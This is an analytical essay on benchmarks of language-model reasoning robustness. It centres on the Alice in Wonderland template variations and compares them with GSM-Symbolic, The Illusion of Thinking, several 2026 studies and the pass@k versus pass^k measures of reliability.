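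The gap for o3-mini is real, but its cause is open to question. Jitsev and his co-authors attribute such gaps to a generalization deficit because they hold that changing M leaves the difficulty unchanged. That is doubtful for Colleague Circles. A reader might easily take Matilda, who appears late in the text, for an extra woman in Alice's circle. With M = 6, that mistake gives an answer of eight (Alice, her six female colleagues and the other woman in Bob's circle). With M = 1, Alice's only female colleague must be Matilda, and the same mistake would give Alice two female colleagues just after the text says she has one. The mistake also contradicts the text when M = 6, but the larger number makes the contradiction harder to notice.

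This would still be a mistake, because the text says that Alice has six female colleagues "in total" and that Matilda is part of her circle. But M = 1 would be easier for people too. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, o1-mini and the larger distilled models show remarkably similar patterns of success across the variations, which is another reason to suspect the text. Models from different companies are unlikely to share such a pattern by accident. Common training data might produce it, but so might differences in difficulty between the variations.

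AIW+ has a similar problem. R1-Distilled-Llama-70B solved variations 1 and 6 almost every time but variation 4 less than 40 percent of the time. In variation 4, Alice has one sister and three brothers, and her father's brother has five nephews and nieces. Those five are Alice and her siblings, so the subtraction gives 5 − 5 = 0, which means the father's two sisters, whom the text mentions, have no children. In variations 1 and 6, Alice has one sister and one brother, so the same step gives 5 − 3 = 2. The formula is identical, but a zero may look like an error.

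AIW Friends doesn't have the complications of Matilda or subtraction, so the fluctuations that DeepSeek-R1 and other models show on it are better evidence of a generalization deficit than o3-mini's larger drop on Colleague Circles.

Two simple experiments could help settle the matter for the harder problems. One is to state outright that Matilda is one of Alice's six female colleagues. If o3-mini then succeeds, it had failed mostly because it misread that relationship. The other is to give each variation to people and compare their success rates, much as Scale AI did when it matched GSM1k to GSM8K.

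## The proposal for controlled variation tests, and the models of 2026

Jitsev and his co-authors want other researchers to build benchmarks the way they built AIW, with templates in place of fixed questions. Nezhurina and colleagues never set the method out as a recipe, but their practice amounts to six steps:

1. Write a short template for a problem that people find easy and that has one clear answer.
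2. Generate several instances that differ only in details irrelevant to the solution, such as the numbers.
3. Run each instance many times, with more than one prompt, and calculate a correct response rate for each.
4. Report the spread between instances as well as the average.
5. Add control problems that test the separate steps.
6. Keep some problems unpublished until after the test.

The authors followed the last step with AIW Extended but do not explicitly recommend it.

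A controlled variation test can separate models that score similarly on standardized benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 0.887 on MMLU and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.82. Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged above 0.3 across AIW, AIW Extended and AIW Friends, while GPT-4o-mini averaged below 0.1. But the template has to suit the models. The smallest models all score near 0 on AIW, so the researchers compared them on the control problems instead.

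Strong models create the opposite difficulty, because 30 or 60 trials are enough to detect a swing from 0 to 1 but not a small one. Suppose a model's true rates on two variations are 0.99 and 0.95. With 60 trials each, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.99 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05)/60) ≈ 0.031,

so the gap of 0.04 is only about 1.3 standard errors. It takes around 144 trials per variation to bring it to two. A user would notice the difference, since one version of the question fails five times as often as the other.

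The authors also expect built-in variations to counter test-set leakage. Changing the numbers keeps a model from relying on memorized answers, but it offers little protection against training on the template itself, as the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B showed. A lasting test would need a supply of new templates, because models can be trained on each one once it is published.

### A benchmark that tries to refute

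According to the journal version, new benchmarks should follow the principle of falsifiability, which the philosopher Karl Popper set out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Popper argued that one contrary observation can refute a general statement, but no number of confirming ones can prove it, so scientists should look for the observations most likely to prove their theories wrong.

A standardized benchmark mostly counts successes. A test based on Popper's approach would start from a claim, such as that a model reliably solves elementary school problems. If that claim is true, the model should do about equally well on every variation of such a problem. The testers then look for a variation on which it fails. If they find one, the claim is false as stated, however many other problems the model has solved. Nezhurina and colleagues add that the failures show developers what to improve,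 and that such testing gives the public some protection from overblown claims.

The principle is hard to apply to language models. Everyone accepts that models make some errors, so one wrong answer does not refute any interesting claim. The claim needs to specify an accuracy rate, such as "at least 99 percent correct on every variation", and developers seldom specify one. The prediction also depends on the variations being equally hard, which is doubtful for Colleague Circles.

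Jitsev and colleagues wrote harder problems until o1-preview failed. This is a sound way to test a claim of robustness but a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter errors. They call the lack of diversity among their variations a "key limitation" and suggest that future work use programs to generate variations across more types of problem.

*OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, shows that this is feasible. They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics, from arithmetic to logic puzzles, and computed the answers by program. But they wanted parameters that change the path to the solution, and object that new numbers alone often leave it intact, whereas Jitsev wants the path to stay the same. The leading models' accuracy fell to near zero as complexity rose, which measures how far their ability extends but not how steady it is at a given level. A researcher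 could hold each generator's complexity fixed and measure how much accuracy varies between instances, which would give an AIW-style test with 40 templates.

### Two related tests from Apple

The benchmark closest to AIW is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, who turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of the set by changing names and numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues call the approach similar to their own but argue that its results show no breakdown in strong models. GPT-4o's scores varied by 0.07 between versions of the set, compared with 0.67 between variations of AIW. Even the small Llama 3 8B averaged above 0.69, though it stayed below 0.15 on AIW. Nezhurina's team suspects that leakage of GSM8K may have hidden the deficit.

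A simpler explanation for the difference in spread is that each *GSM-Symbolic* score is an average over 100 different questions, while each AIW rate is for a single question. If a model's swings on different questions are independent, averaging over 100 of them shrinks the spread by a factor of √100 = 10, from 0.67 to about 0.07. The match with the *GSM-Symbolic* spread is partly luck, because that test compares 50 sets and AIW compares four variations. Still, the small spread in *GSM-Symbolic* is not evidence that GPT-4o was steady on each question.

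The average score is better evidence. GPT-4o scored about 0.95 on the original GSM8K, well within the range of its scores on the variants. A model with 95 percent accuracy cannot be failing many of the questions, so strong models did remain accurate here, and the AIW results do not generalize to every simple word problem.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

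Nezhurina and colleagues object that this design changes a problem's difficulty and the length of its solution together, so a failure could have several causes. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that makes each move correctly with a probability of 0.999 completes the five-disk puzzle 97 percent of the time but the ten-disk puzzle only 36 percent of the time, even though its skill at each step has not changed. Sun and colleagues likewise observed that some low scores on complex problems came from models avoiding tedious computations, not from errors in arithmetic.

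Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that the automatic scoring counted deliberately shortened answers as reasoning failures. When asked to write a program that prints the moves instead, models succeeded with 15 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

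Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke, but its point about River Crossing is correct and serious. Its point about output limits is weaker for medium-sized towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limits, and the models were already failing at that size. AIW avoids this dispute because its answer is a single small number.

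### Independent tests of 2026

One search of recent preprints found no AIW results for models released in late 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. The newest models in the journal version date from 2025. Other researchers have tested later models on related problems, with mixed results.

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 popular riddles and altered each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times. A hundred people recruited through Princeton University answered six questions each.

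| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people, average | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

The study also found that memorization can lower a score. The researchers tested memorization by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A test that includes both versions can therefore detect memorization that would only raise the score on a standardized benchmark.

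The altered riddles are not controlled variations in Jitsev's sense, because they change what the solver has to do. The question "How is this possible?" also encourages solvers to look for tricks, although the human participants read the same words and mostly did not. More importantly, Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning. Reasoning models did much better than conventional ones on the AIW problems, so the results may not apply to the same models with extended reasoning. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91 percent over both versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

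Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied what reinforcement learning adds. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then compared the two on the test. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the two copies scored nearly the same, although one would expect the second to have a large advantage. On GSM8K, the copy trained on the training questions scored 91.72 percent and the copy trained on the test questions scored 91.87 percent. On MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, the scores were 74.04 and 74.00 percent, respectively.

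These experiments complicate the argument about leakage, since seeing the test itself gave almost no benefit beyond practice on similar questions. A score can therefore overstate general ability even if the test questions have stayed secret, because the training questions are so similar to them.

Chen and colleagues stress-tested such models in three further experiments, two of which bear directly on generalization. In the first, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar in meaning to the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.25 percentage points higher than its untrained version on the nearest set and 2.5 points lower on the farthest. That loss is only two problems out of 80, so it is weak evidence that training did harm. But the gain shrank at every step, and a smaller model showed the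 same pattern.

The other experiment replaced a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, but the model used the usual order. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. Reviewers judged about 95 percent of a sample of the altered problems solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. But working against a habit is harder for people too, and both models are small and belong to a series from 2024. The results are better evidence about how benchmarks work than about the best models of late 2026.

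A more recent test, *DominoBench* (2026), uses pairs of nearly identical still images that differ in what happens to one person. A model that gives the same answer for both images must be wrong about one of them. Closed models gave the same answer for both in 37 to 76 percent of pairs, and in 15 to 37 percent when the prompt supplied the deciding calculation. Unlike AIW, which changes details that should not matter, *DominoBench* changes one that should. Some of the errors may come from misreading the images rather than from faulty reasoning.

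### What leaked answers cannot explain

The strongest case against Jitsev's argument is what models have achieved since his tests. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got 49 right, and several answers that the graders first marked wrong exposed errors in the human solutions. In the same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

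Leakage cannot explain either result, because the physics answers were unpublished and there was no existing proof of the conjecture to copy. These models can generalize to new problems, whatever share of the 2024 scores came from familiar test problems.

A defender of the models can also argue that success on long problems is evidence of reliability on short ones. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and the model cannot correct itself. To succeed 98 percent of the time, it needs a success rate per step of 0.98^(1/100), or about 0.9998, which is one error in roughly 5,000 steps. A model that miscounted Alice's sisters half the time would seem unlikely to get such a calculation right.

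The AIW results support the same conclusion, since o1-preview, a 2024 model, already solved the original problem almost every time. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer, and it would be surprising if they still failed on AIW as GPT-4 did.

### Peak ability and reliability

Jitsev still has a reply, because solving hard problems is different from answering easy ones reliably. NuminaMath-7B did well on private olympiad-style problems but almost never solved AIW. That model was small and specialized, so it is an imperfect guide to GPT-6 Astra, but its results show that success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones.

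The argument from long calculations also has gaps. A reasoning model can check its work and go back, so it may reach the right result despite making many errors. Reliability in the algebra of a physics calculation also does not necessarily extend to a casually worded question about a family, where the difficulty is noticing whom to count.

Proofs are especially weak evidence of reliability, because a model needs to succeed only once to produce one. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The resulting manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is about 9 percent, which is a remarkable rate for research problems, but a reader who sees only the successes would not know about the other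 91 percent.

Two ways of scoring repeated attempts make the distinction precise. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, called pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, called pass^k in some benchmarks for AI agents. For p = 0.5 and k = 10, pass@k is 99.9 percent and pass^k is 0.1 percent. Pass@k matters to a mathematician looking for one valid proof, while pass^k matters to a company that lets a model answer customers without supervision.

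TheoPhysEval is harder for Jitsev to answer than the proofs, because 49 out of 50 is a high average and not a selection of the best results. Even so, 50 problems leave the true success rate uncertain, between about 0.89 and just under 1. A score over different problems also doesn't show whether success on any one of them depends on irrelevant details. Someone would have to vary each calculation and repeat it to find out.

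The same test on easy problems would be cheap. Running four variations of a new, unpublished template 300 times each would produce 1,200 answers and cost $12 at one cent an answer. If a model made no errors in 300 trials on a variation, its true error rate on that variation would probably be below 1 percent.
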